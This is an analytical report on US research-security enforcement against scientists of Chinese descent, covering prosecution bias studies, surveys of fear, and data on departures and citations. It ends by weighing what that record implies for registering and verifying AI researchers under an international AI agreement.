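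There are other reasons for caution. Kim's search missed 43 cases that appeared in a law firm's database. The first study's 21 percent is based on only ten defendants with Chinese names, and Kim used a one-sided test, which requires less evidence than the usual two-sided test. However, he counted four fugitives, all Chinese, as guilty, which worked against his thesis.

In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon rejects the first study's method and data and concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable. The objection matters because a Chinese citizen who plans to return home may have motives and opportunities that an American of Chinese descent lacks. Sorting defendants by name puts both in the same group, so a difference between nationalities could look like a difference between ethnic groups.

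The second study partly supports this. Kim identified 49 percent of the defendants of Chinese descent as foreign nationals, compared with 2 percent of those with Western names. Nationality could therefore explain much of the difference in who faced charges. It does not explain why charges failed so often against Chinese American defendants, 31 percent of whom were possibly innocent. Kim assumed that defendants were citizens unless a document showed otherwise, so he probably counted some foreigners as Americans, but those errors would have to account for a large gap.

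*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a larger study that used the outcome test on 253 cases involving 384 individuals. Defendants with Chinese names faced 2.6 more counts on average but were 13.2 percent more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. Prosecutors did not treat Chinese Americans significantly better than Chinese nationals. The researchers supplemented court records with cases from Justice Department press releases, which Kim had avoided in his first study because prosecutors choose which cases to publicize. His second study found that the department announced charges against 83 percent of defendants with Chinese names and 51 percent of those with Western names.

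All three studies draw on many of the same prosecutions, so their agreement is less convincing than if they were independent. Still, they make it fairly likely that prosecutors brought weaker trade-secret cases against people with Chinese names. Mulvenon's point about nationality is more persuasive as an explanation of who was charged than of how the cases ended.

These rates are a poor guide to the cases against professors accused of hiding grants, because only 3 percent of the cases in Kim's second study involved alleged theft from academic or government research institutions. In *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, Gorski and Toomey (2021), two lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, point out that the study leaves out an enormous number of charges brought against people of Asian descent under other laws. Xi's case, for example, is outside the sample because prosecutors charged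 him with wire fraud. Gorski and Toomey think the targeting goes further than the study suggests. They may be right, but this is hard to test in the research-integrity cases because there were few defendants of other backgrounds, such as Charles Lieber, to compare with those of Chinese descent.

### Do the agencies guard against discrimination?

GAO looked for five safeguards that could help the five largest research funders comply with the CHIPS and Science Act's ban on discrimination:

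| Agency | Clear written process | Demographic data | Several levels of review | Staff training | Public commitment by leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Energy Department | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| NASA | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| NIH | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| NSF | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several levels of review make it harder for one prejudiced official to decide a case alone, but they offer less protection if all the reviewers have the same assumptions. Training might help with that. NIH has contacted institutions about hundreds of scientists but provides no training on discrimination in these reviews. NSF trains its grant administrators and program officers on the risks of discrimination.

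None of the five agencies has assessed whether its safeguards work. GAO recommended that all five do so, and NIH and NASA agreed. NSF said it would consider the idea for the next phase of its TRUST pilot, and the Defense Department did not comment. The Energy Department disagreed because it had designed its process to prevent discrimination and its civil rights office had reviewed the framework. Those steps are a reason to expect the process to be fair, but they don't show how officials use it. GAO lists all its recommendations as open, which means it has not yet confirmed what the agencies have done about them.

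Of the five agencies, only NIH has demographic data it can link to its cases. Officials at other agencies cited a lack of staff and money, legal obstacles, and concern that scientists would fear how the agency might use the information. That concern is understandable, since a scientist who already feels watched may not want to tell a security office their ethnicity. But without such data, outsiders have to rely on the agencies' assurances. A 2025 executive order may also limit what agencies can analyze.

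An independent body could hold the data and publish only totals, which would keep individual answers away from the people who review cases. NSF must survey university faculty by August 2027 on their race, ethnicity, sex and citizenship. The survey could supply some of the population figures missing from GAO's analysis, but it won't cover national origin, so it won't distinguish scientists of Chinese descent from other Asian Americans.

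## Did enforcement drive scientists away from research, grants or the country?

Enforcement frightened many scientists of Chinese descent, and it probably led some of them to drop Chinese collaborators or avoid federal grants. The evidence that it drove them out of the country is much weaker. Moves to China rose after 2018, but they had been rising about as fast before, and Chinese students began to turn away from American universities in 2016, two years before NIH's letter. No study has separated the effect of having to disclose foreign ties from the effect of seeing colleagues prosecuted.

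### What scientists said about their fears

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had ever held a federal grant, 45 percent had considered avoiding further applications.

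Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 72 percent includes 21 percent who were unsure whether they felt safe, so 51 percent felt unsafe. Scientists who had considered avoiding federal grants may still have applied for them. And 89 percent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

The recruitment method is a bigger problem. The survey went out through the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. The forum asked its 55 members to forward the link to Chinese American faculty, and asked the presidents of 11 professional and alumni associations to send it to their members. Nobody knows how many people received it, so the response rate can't be calculated. Scientists who felt threatened had more reason to reply, and they knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues warn that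 both effects would exaggerate the harm. For example, if scientists who had thought of leaving were twice as likely to reply as others, a true share of 44 percent would have appeared as 61 percent.

Lee and Li, in *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, recruited more systematically and included a comparison group. They worked at the University of Arizona with the Committee of 100, which had also backed Kim's second study of trade-secret cases. Between May and July 2021 they emailed all 14,247 scientists with Chinese surnames on a list from 83 leading universities, and a similar number of randomly chosen scientists with other surnames.

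| Response | Chinese descent | Other scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Feared surveillance by the US government | 51% | 12% |
| Felt racially profiled by the US government | 42% | 9% |
| Said FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay (foreign citizens only) | 42% | 7% |
| Had limited communication with collaborators in China (recent collaborators only) | 41% | 13% |
| Had ended or suspended a collaboration early (recent collaborators only) | 20% | 12% |

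Only 6.8 percent of the people contacted for the survey replied, so the most worried scientists may be overrepresented here too. But fear could also have kept people from replying. Some of Lee's Chinese colleagues told her they would have thought the survey was an FBI trap if they had not known her, and one respondent admitted changing answers about collaboration to protect themselves.

A third survey, by researchers at the University of Michigan, had a much higher response rate, 32 percent, but covered only members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities. Xie and colleagues report that 59 percent of its 295 respondents did not feel safe and 28 percent had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 51 and 34 percent in their own survey. Bias may have led all three surveys to overstate the fear, but it would have to be enormous to account for all of it.

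Lee and Li also asked scientists why they had ended collaborations. Of the 65 respondents of Chinese descent who had done so, 51 (78 percent) said they wanted to distance themselves from collaborators because of the China Initiative, compared with nine of the 33 other scientists (27 percent). Across both groups, 39 percent mentioned travel bans or visa problems, so those restrictions also had some effect.

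### Did scientists avoid federal grants?

Among the 445 respondents who told Xie and colleagues that they meant to avoid federal grants, the most common reason was fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, cited by 84 percent, while 66 percent worried that Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. The fear of liability is the most direct evidence that enforcement deterred people from seeking grants, because hardly anyone would fear prosecution over a form if nobody had been prosecuted over one.

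Hostility in daily life, rather than enforcement, could well explain why scientists considered leaving the country, but it is a poor explanation for why they considered avoiding grants. Xie and colleagues found that 83 percent of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year. Scientists who were often insulted had about three times the odds of considering a move abroad, compared with similar colleagues who had not been insulted. Insults did not predict whether scientists considered avoiding grants, but fear of conducting research predicted about four times the odds of doing so.

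It is harder to show that scientists acted on these intentions. Xie and colleagues cite a report in *Science* that applications to NSF fell by 17 percent between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists. The larger fall among Asian American scientists suggests that enforcement may have deterred some of them, but most of that period came before the China Initiative, and figures comparing only the first and last years don't show when the gap opened.

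When Xie and colleagues controlled for fear, the odds that life scientists would consider avoiding grants were less than half those for mathematicians and physical scientists. Many life scientists depend on NIH money, which leaves them less choice.

### Did departures speed up after 2018?

Xie and colleagues measured departures using a database of scientific papers. They took authors with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution, and counted them as leaving when they stopped listing American affiliations and began publishing from abroad. Many of these people must have been recent graduates, since a doctoral student's first paper would normally list their American university.

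Stanford SCCEI's research brief *Reverse Brain Drain* reports that the published version of the study counts 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, with the annual number rising from 900 to 2,621. It also reports that departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. The study's supplement, quoted in Chemistry World, places the higher rate "in the last three years" of the data, 2019 to 2021, but the quoted sentence does not identify the earlier period used for comparison.

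The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline. If departures had grown at a constant 10.2 percent a year, the rate that turns 900 into 2,621 over 11 years, they would have averaged about 1,370 a year in 2010–2018 and 2,390 in 2019–2021, an increase of 74 percent without any acceleration. So if Xie and colleagues compared the last three years with all the earlier ones, the existing trend would account for almost all of their 75 percent increase.

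The 2022 version gives annual counts of scientists who moved to China, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Field | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | Growth 2015–18 | Growth 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 110 | 196 | 298 | 78% | 52% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 279 | 416 | 639 | 49% | 54% |
| Life science | 294 | 393 | 478 | 34% | 22% |
| Social sciences and other | 32 | 57 | 75 | 78% | 32% |
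| All | 715 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 49% | 40% |

Xie and colleagues wrote that the trend accelerated after 2018. The annual total did rise more in the three years after 2018 (by 428) than in the three years before (by 347), but its growth rate fell slightly. Life scientists, the group most exposed to NIH's inquiries, had the slowest growth.

These counts show no clear break at 2018, but they do not rule out an effect from enforcement. The pandemic made it hard to move to China in 2020 and 2021, so departures might have slowed much more without enforcement, though that is a guess.

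About three in five survey respondents had thought about leaving the country, but Xie and colleagues describe the number of scientists who returned to China as very small relative to the Chinese American scientific workforce.

### Better offers in China

China had been working to bring scientists home for more than a decade before the China Initiative. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarizes a 2026 study by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou that tracked scientists who published in highly selective journals. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States.

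The pattern across fields fits the attraction of Chinese science better than pressure from NIH's inquiries. Over the two decades, the most-cited scientists in the United States became increasingly likely to return compared with their less-cited colleagues, and chemists accounted for almost all of this change. Chemistry was also the field in which China had advanced furthest. By 2022, nearly half the papers in these journals had authors based there. China's share grew most slowly in the life sciences.

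Scientists' destinations also suggest that China had a strong pull. The share of departing scientists who moved there rose from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2021, according to figures published by Xie and colleagues. That means roughly four times as many moved to China, but less than twice as many moved to all other countries combined. A scientist who only wanted to escape American investigators could have gone to Canada or Britain. Still, an offer from Beijing that a professor would have declined in 2015 may have looked better after a colleague's arrest, and publication records can't show how much each reason mattered.

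### What happened to scientists with Chinese co-authors?

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the work of scientists who mostly stayed. It compared the change in output after 2018 among 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with the change among 78,086 who had collaborated only with other foreign countries.

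A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. In the group with Chinese co-authors, work published in 2015–2018 had earned an average of 384 citations per scientist per year, while work from 2019–2021 had earned 147. In the comparison group, the average fell from 114 to 48. If the first group's average had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 161. The actual figure was about 9 percent lower, and Jia and colleagues tried to explain this extra decline.

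The analysis adjusted for lasting differences between individuals, changes that affected everyone in a given year, and the scientists' earlier productivity and ethnicity. After these adjustments, the group with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected. Citations were 10.1 percent lower for the group's biomedical papers and 10.5 percent lower for all its papers. The loss in papers was small, about one per scientist every eight years, so nearly all the effect was in citations.

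Very few of these people were under investigation. NIH had disclosed cases involving 214 scientists by July 2021, and even if all of them belonged to the group, they would have made up only 0.6 percent of it. Investigations of individuals therefore can't directly account for much of a 10 percent loss. Most of the loss must have come from something that affected thousands of other people, such as fear, lost collaborations or the pandemic.

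Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists at five institutions, two of whom had lost NIH funding for several years. Others were reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions because any reporting mistake might attract scrutiny, and some had lost access to students, laboratories or equipment in China. Two felt they had done their best research with Chinese colleagues. These accounts make a chilling effect plausible, but the sample is too small to show how common it was.

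Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the papers had become less useful or because other scientists had become less willing to cite them. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that research teams in China began to cite American work less after 2016. Scientists with Chinese co-authors probably have more readers in China, so they would lose more citations from this shift even if their research was as good as before.

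### Was it the pandemic?

The pandemic could have hurt scientists with Chinese collaborators more than those with European ones, because China's travel restrictions were unusually strict. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019. This weakens the pandemic explanation but doesn't rule it out, because papers published in 2019 receive most of their citations in later years. They also found that leaving out papers about COVID-19 made no difference.

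Their comparison of fields is more useful. The loss of citations was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and in fields with more US–China collaboration. The pandemic would also have done most damage where collaboration with China was common, so the collaboration pattern could reflect either the pandemic or enforcement. The NIH pattern is better evidence for enforcement, because it is harder to see why a closed border would do more harm in fields with more NIH funding. However, it was less than half as strong as the collaboration pattern.

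Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors lost citations at nearly the same rate overall, but Asian scientists lost about 7 percentage points more on NIH-funded papers and had no extra loss on other papers. This is consistent with some of them losing NIH grants or no longer applying, though Jia and colleagues did not examine applications.

### Students, visas and hostility

Flynn and colleagues used data that end in 2019, so the pandemic could not affect their results. They collected academic CVs that scientists had posted online, inferred ethnicity from names, and compared ethnically Chinese students with other students before and after 2016, when Donald Trump's first presidential campaign made hostility to China a prominent theme.

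After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university for a science doctorate. This was a relative fall of about 15 percent, given that 24 percent of all students in the data chose one. The drop was 5.7 points among those whose earlier degree came from a top-ranked university. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost at least 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. Ethnically Chinese students who earned American degrees also became about 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the country.

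Many of these students went to other English-speaking countries. They were no more likely to enroll in China, so better offers there do not explain the fall in enrollment. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no increase in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants, so refusals are not an obvious explanation either. But refusal rates leave out students who never applied, and in 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in some sensitive fields.

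The decline began two years before NIH's letter and the China Initiative, so enforcement can't have started it. Most doctoral students also had no disclosures to file. Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline to perceived hostility, partly because Chinese applications and enrollments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Federal investigators worked under the same rules in every state, so enforcement alone would not produce that difference. Enforcement could still have made the decline worse, and the enrollment gap kept widening through 2019.

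Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive than comparable colleagues and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier draft had put the productivity loss at up to 6 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to method. By contrast, Jia and colleagues found that Asian life scientists without Chinese co-authors gained about 9 percent in citations relative to similar non-Asian scientists after 2018. The two studies used different measures, and "Asian" covers many people who are not Chinese, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat either number as the general effect of being a Chinese scientist in America.

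### Computer science

Computer scientists matter most for any comparison with AI, but the evidence about them is thin. Xie and colleagues counted AI researchers under engineering and computer science. That group's odds of considering avoiding federal grants were about 1.6 times those of mathematicians and physical scientists, but the difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for fear. In Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, Kai Li, a Princeton computer scientist who was not involved in the survey, described the same reluctance to apply for grants.

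Song-Chun Zhu, one of the prominent scientists who left, directed a center for computer vision at UCLA. He announced in 2019 that he planned to return to China and later became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. An article on Chinese social media thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending him back, but a deanship is also a very good offer, and his case can't show which reason mattered more. Moves to China in engineering and computer science barely increased in the initiative's first full year, from 196 in 2018 to 202 in 2019, but rose to 298 by 2021.

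*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examines 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent working in the United States. About half had entered American academia since 2018, which the study interprets as a sign that tensions had damaged the profession, especially its older members. The data don't support that conclusion. A group that grows by 10 percent a year, the average rate in the study, doubles in just over seven years, so about half its members will be recent arrivals even if nobody leaves. To detect an exodus, researchers would need to track the people who were professors in 2018 and count how many left. The figures do show that American universities kept hiring computer scientists of Chinese descent throughout the China Initiative.

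More recent departures are even harder to attribute to a single cause. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that the second Trump administration has added uncertainty about research funding to the scrutiny of China. A scientist who leaves now may be worried about an investigation, a canceled grant or both. One scholar told the magazine that the loss of future doctoral students might eventually matter more than the departures.

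### The duty to disclose or the prosecutions?

NIH's letter and the China Initiative came about ten weeks apart, so annual data can't separate their effects. Jia and colleagues date the effect from NIH's letter, but scientists could have changed their behavior because they read about arrests in 2019. Lee and Li asked about the FBI and the China Initiative, so the responses are little evidence of the effect of grant forms.

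Xie and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of disclosure itself. In their survey, 42 percent of respondents had received questions about disclosures from their institutions in the previous two years. They were no more likely to consider avoiding grants or leaving the country than similar respondents who had not been questioned. But the analysis compared people who were equally fearful, so if the questions had frightened scientists into avoiding grants, it would have hidden that effect. Xie and colleagues could check this by repeating the analysis without the measures of fear.

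Many scientists probably could not separate the disclosure rules from the threat of prosecution. The 84 percent who feared liability for mistakes worried about disclosure forms because prosecutors might use the forms against them. One professor, who was not Asian, told Lee and Li that a university warning to declare all scientific collaboration with China had infringed academic freedom. The professor feared an FBI investigation and had retired early, partly because of government policy.

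Universities also discouraged collaboration with China. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 80 percent of those who answered the question thought their university had encouraged work with China before 2018, while only 3 percent thought it still did. Lee and Li found that scientists who felt such discouragement were more likely to have limited contact with Chinese collaborators, and that discouragement was more strongly linked to limited contact than fear of surveillance was. A university can therefore deter research that neither the disclosure rules nor the criminal law forbids. Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged in a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box* that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, but she did not say which actions had done the most harm.

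The end of the China Initiative in February 2022 offers a better test of whether prosecution or disclosure deterred scientists more. The disclosure rules remained and became more detailed, while the Justice Department promised to be more careful with academic cases. Collaborations and grant applications should then have started to recover if prosecution had been the main deterrent, and stayed low if disclosure had been. But the publication data that Xie, Jia and Flynn and their colleagues used all end by 2021. Junming Huang, one of Xie's co-authors, told Physics World that attitudes had taken about a year to change after the initiative began and would take longer to recover, so researchers would need several years of newer data.

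NSF adopted the common forms well before NIH, which could help researchers isolate the effect of the paperwork. They could compare how often scientists with Chinese collaborators applied to each agency during the gap. The funding turmoil of 2025 would complicate the comparison, but the agencies already have the application records it requires.

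## How would declaring AI researchers under an international agreement differ?

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to check on one another. Most proposals focus on computer chips, which inspectors can count, but they also cover people, who know what their organization is working on and may talk. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested that inspectors interview key staff when they visit AI developers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argued that large groups find it hard to hide a violation without leaks, and that interviews and whistleblower programs need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both as highly feasible within a year. The newest proposal, by Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions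 on Frontier AI Research*, goes further by having high-risk organizations and researchers declare themselves to an international authority and accept monitoring.

Like the American disclosure rules, a register of AI researchers would probably produce confusing definitions, honest mistakes and frightened scientists. The American record is poor evidence, though, about whether a state could hide a research team, because American agencies were looking for ties that their own government wanted to find.

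### Who would be on the list?

A scientist appears on a US disclosure form because a university has applied for funding for a particular project. An AI agreement would have no such application to start from, so its drafters would have to define whom it covers. Scher describes high-risk researchers as those relatively likely to do important prohibited work, for instance because their legitimate work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources. A personnel department could not identify these people just by looking up its records.

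*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and several co-authors, would cover people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in "adjacent areas". Its notes show how much depends on the definition:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
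| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

By 2026 Scher considered tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for the relevant researchers.

The American evidence on definitions applies almost completely to declaring AI researchers. American scientists had to guess whether an honorary title counted. Similarly, two honest AI companies could easily make different decisions about whether to declare a contractor who prepares training data, a professor who consults two days a month, or a manager who approves experiments but writes no code.

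Declaring all technical staff at named companies would be simpler. But as Wasil and colleagues point out, a developer could then do the work in an organization not registered as an AI developer. Canada's list of research institutions has the same weakness.

### Who would want to hide someone?

In most of the American cases, a scientist hid a foreign tie from an employer and a funding agency that both had reasons to uncover it. Under a treaty, the government that signs the declaration might itself hide researchers, possibly with help from the companies that employ them.

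Whether the American evidence applies therefore depends on who is cheating. A researcher at a declared company who secretly helps an undeclared laboratory would be in much the same position as a professor with a hidden post in Shanghai, with the same conflict of commitment that worried NIH. The company would probably want to know, and could search email as Moffitt Cancer Center did. Scher suggests borrowing the methods companies already use to catch employees with secret second jobs, such as checking badge records and network activity.

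*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against relying on personnel to detect a secret national project. A government can give a believable account of what a declared team does, but it has great difficulty proving that no other team exists. A government hiding a team can choose loyal people for the prohibited work, keep them away from interviewers and threaten their families. NIH's figures can't show how often such concealment would succeed, because nobody knows how many well-hidden scientists NIH missed.

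In the American cases, some foreign institutions sent universities letters with false assurances about their scientists, and some talent contracts required secrecy. Inspectors therefore should not treat a government's confirmation of its own declaration as independent evidence.

Baker and colleagues' argument about leaks depends heavily on the size of the secret team. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is

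1 − 0.99ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people. That gives about 5 percent for a team of five, 39 percent for 50 people and more than 99 percent for 500. But if the government picks people who are only a tenth as likely to talk, the figure for 500 falls to about 39 percent. Members of a real team also influence one another, so the true chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues accept that a small, carefully vetted group could defeat these methods. Such a group might be enough for frontier work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget to develop a frontier model.

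As a model for encouraging reports, Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One reason to be careful with rewards is that the informant who reported Franklin Tao, the Kansas chemist, had first demanded money from him.

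### What could outsiders check?

About half of the cases that NIH raised with research institutions began when its staff compared grant files with published papers. AI companies also publish some contributors' names, usually as credits in a report on a new model. Baker and colleagues counted the names credited for GPT-4, the first Gemini and Llama 3, and the draft treaty's notes give counts for Llama 3 and five other models.

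| Model | Company | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| Gemini | Google | 1,254 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 or 559 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |

According to the draft treaty's notes, Anthropic and xAI did not publish enough detail for a count. An outsider therefore could not have started from a list of credits for these two major American developers.

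The two figures for Llama 3 come from different counts of the names in the same paper. Baker and colleagues left out outside collaborators, which may explain the difference of 30 people. OpenAI's total rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but that doesn't show that the company became more open, since the lists don't define "contributor" consistently. The GPT-4 figure also excludes Microsoft, which helped design the training infrastructure.

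The draft treaty adds up its counts for six models, each from a different company, and gets 2,708 people. It then allows for companies that publish too little and estimates a total of about 5,000 researchers. This is a sensible rough figure, but it is partly extrapolated from the published names, so using it to calculate what share of researchers those names cover would be partly circular. Some people may also appear twice because they moved between companies.

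Credits could still support the kind of check that NIH made. If the report on Qwen3 credits an engineer whom China has not declared, another government can ask why, without inspections or spying. The American evidence applies to this narrow task, including its warnings about people who share a name or have changed jobs since a paper appeared. It doesn't apply to secret models, because nobody publishes credits for them. A credit also shows only that someone worked on a particular model, whereas NIH's best leads were papers that revealed a second employer or an outside funder.

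An agreement might shrink this public record further. The draft treaty would forbid publishing prohibited research, and Scher proposes that authorities review other sensitive work before publication. If a prominent researcher suddenly stops publishing today, that might be a useful clue, but it would be a much weaker one once the rules required many researchers to publish less. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, systematically analyzes scientific literature. Scher thinks the practice would suit AI but expects it to work mainly against people who break the rules openly.

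Inspectors could also question people. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a right to interview staff, and the IAEA can interview declared nuclear workers. American experience suggests that interviews work much better when the questioner already has documentary evidence. Some participants at Moffitt came forward on their own, but the scientists in Lauer's composite cases denied foreign work until their schools found the paperwork. An international inspector would often lack such evidence and would not have an employer's authority to search for it.

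Harack and colleagues would rather monitor chips than people because the supply of advanced chips is finite. If factories have made a million chips and inspectors can account for 970,000, at most 30,000 remain for hidden work, unless there is a secret factory. Inspectors can't calculate the number of undeclared researchers this way, because universities train new ones every year and a physicist can learn machine learning without telling anyone.

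Monitoring chips would leave a gap too, however, and that gap is the best reason to keep track of people. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. A small group could therefore develop many ideas below the treaty's threshold, although it would usually need far more chips to find out whether they work in a large model.

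### What if someone refuses to cooperate?

NIH had power because it could threaten a university's grants, and the university could then remove the scientist. An AI company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose, so the agreement would need another penalty.

Under the draft treaty, each government would create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. Scher thinks penalties could include prison. Scher also thinks a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative. In the American cases, far more scientists lost their jobs than were convicted, which suggests caution about relying on courts.

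AI companies might be less willing than universities to dismiss people, because frontier skills are rare. Dismissal could also make it easier for a secret project to recruit an expert, who would then be unemployed. The draft treaty would let inspectors monitor researchers' employment, and cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. American research-security enforcement had no comparable program and mostly took away jobs and grants.

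Governments have even less leverage over each other. The US can cut off a university's grants, but it can't use grants to put pressure on China. The draft treaty would instead rely mainly on denying AI chips to countries that don't join. Formal rights of inspection may also go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher reports that no member has ever demanded one. The American evidence on leverage is therefore useful for a government dealing with its own companies, but not for one dealing with another government.

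### What controls already exist?

Governments already control some of what researchers may share. Under the US "deemed export" rule, described in the draft treaty's notes, a company may need a license before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States, so it has to know which of its employees count as foreign. Until 1996, the United States treated much cryptography as a military item and restricted its export. Officials can still order inventors to keep certain patent applications secret.

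Canada's research-funding rules also cover AI, through its list of sensitive technologies, and NSF's TRUST reviews will too if the agency carries out its plans. China can already call on its researchers to assist intelligence work under the National Intelligence Law.

Investigations are a less formal control. Seth reported a recent increase in American investigations, but it concerned researchers and professors generally, so it doesn't show how often investigators look at AI company staff.

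None of these measures is a register of AI researchers, but they could supply information for one. Using that information would save work, though a register built from export-control files would begin by sorting people by nationality.

### Could the register become a list of targets?

US disclosures go to a domestic agency, whereas a declaration under a treaty would give names to a rival state. The fewer people who matter, the more valuable their names would be. A list would save a foreign recruiter from having to work out who Luan's 150 people are, and an intelligence service could use it to decide whom to bribe, threaten or hack.

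States have competed for scientists before. At the end of the Second World War, the British and American Alsos Mission captured German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union, and a secret American program hired German rocket engineers. The draft treaty cites both as precedents for controlling dangerous research, but they also show that a government might use a good list of a rival's experts to capture or recruit them.

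Harack and colleagues warn that even a person's home or workplace may be sensitive if the job is important enough. They are especially wary of using AI to monitor researchers continuously, because the resulting data would be extremely valuable to hackers.

The risk depends on what the register adds to public information. A list that only repeated published credits would reveal little, but one that added the undisclosed staff of secretive companies, each person's role and recent job changes would reveal much more. Including nationality would be particularly dangerous, because either government could use it to pick out the Chinese-born employees of American companies. The credits show where people worked but not where they were born. Of the 2,708 people in the draft treaty's count, about 80 percent worked on models from three American companies and 20 percent on models from three Chinese ones.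 Inspectors checking a declaration would rarely need to know where someone was born.

Those employees could face pressure from both sides. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee an interview, to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. That could protect a Chinese researcher who lives in Beijing, but it could also bring a Chinese official into the interview of one who emigrated to California and still has parents in China. The agreement should give the oversight role to the country where the researcher works, or let the researcher choose the country.

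A promise of confidentiality would not be enough to protect declared researchers. The US Education Department promised American universities that it would keep their foreign donors' names confidential, then began publishing them. Governments would have even less reason to keep such a promise to a rival country's researchers.

Harack and colleagues describe a technique called cryptographic escrow that would reduce the risk. They discuss it for information such as the location of sensitive facilities, but it could also work for names. A government would put each entry through a one-way function, which turns data into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse, and hand over only the codes. If inspectors later met an engineer in a data center, they could ask for her entry, repeat the calculation and check the result against the codes they already held. A match would show that the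 government had not added her after the inspectors arrived.

Each entry would also need a long random number, or a rival could run the calculation on every name in a staff directory and look for matches. Even then, inspectors would discover an omission only if they had come across the person in some other way, so hidden teams could remain undetected.

### Is the American precedent any use?

A skeptic could argue that the American system worked, to the extent it did, because the government wanted the truth, papers revealed employers and funders, and universities needed grants. In the hardest AI cases, all three conditions would be missing. The people NIH caught had often left public evidence, which a state that decided to cheat would take care to avoid.

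Automation strengthens this argument. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Anyone can copy such a system, and smaller ones may run on ordinary computers. A secret project might then need chips but hardly any researchers, so an accurate list of people would show little about what a country was doing. Baker and colleagues reply that some humans would probably remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centers. That is a reason to interview these people as well as scientists, but American disclosure rules offer no guidance on doing so because they covered only senior researchers.

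American experience is relevant to most entries in a register, because they would concern people whom nobody was trying to hide. Someone would still have to define a researcher, match names across languages and databases, and decide whether a missing entry was deliberate. But NIH's results are not a sound basis for predicting whether a register would expose a secret state project.

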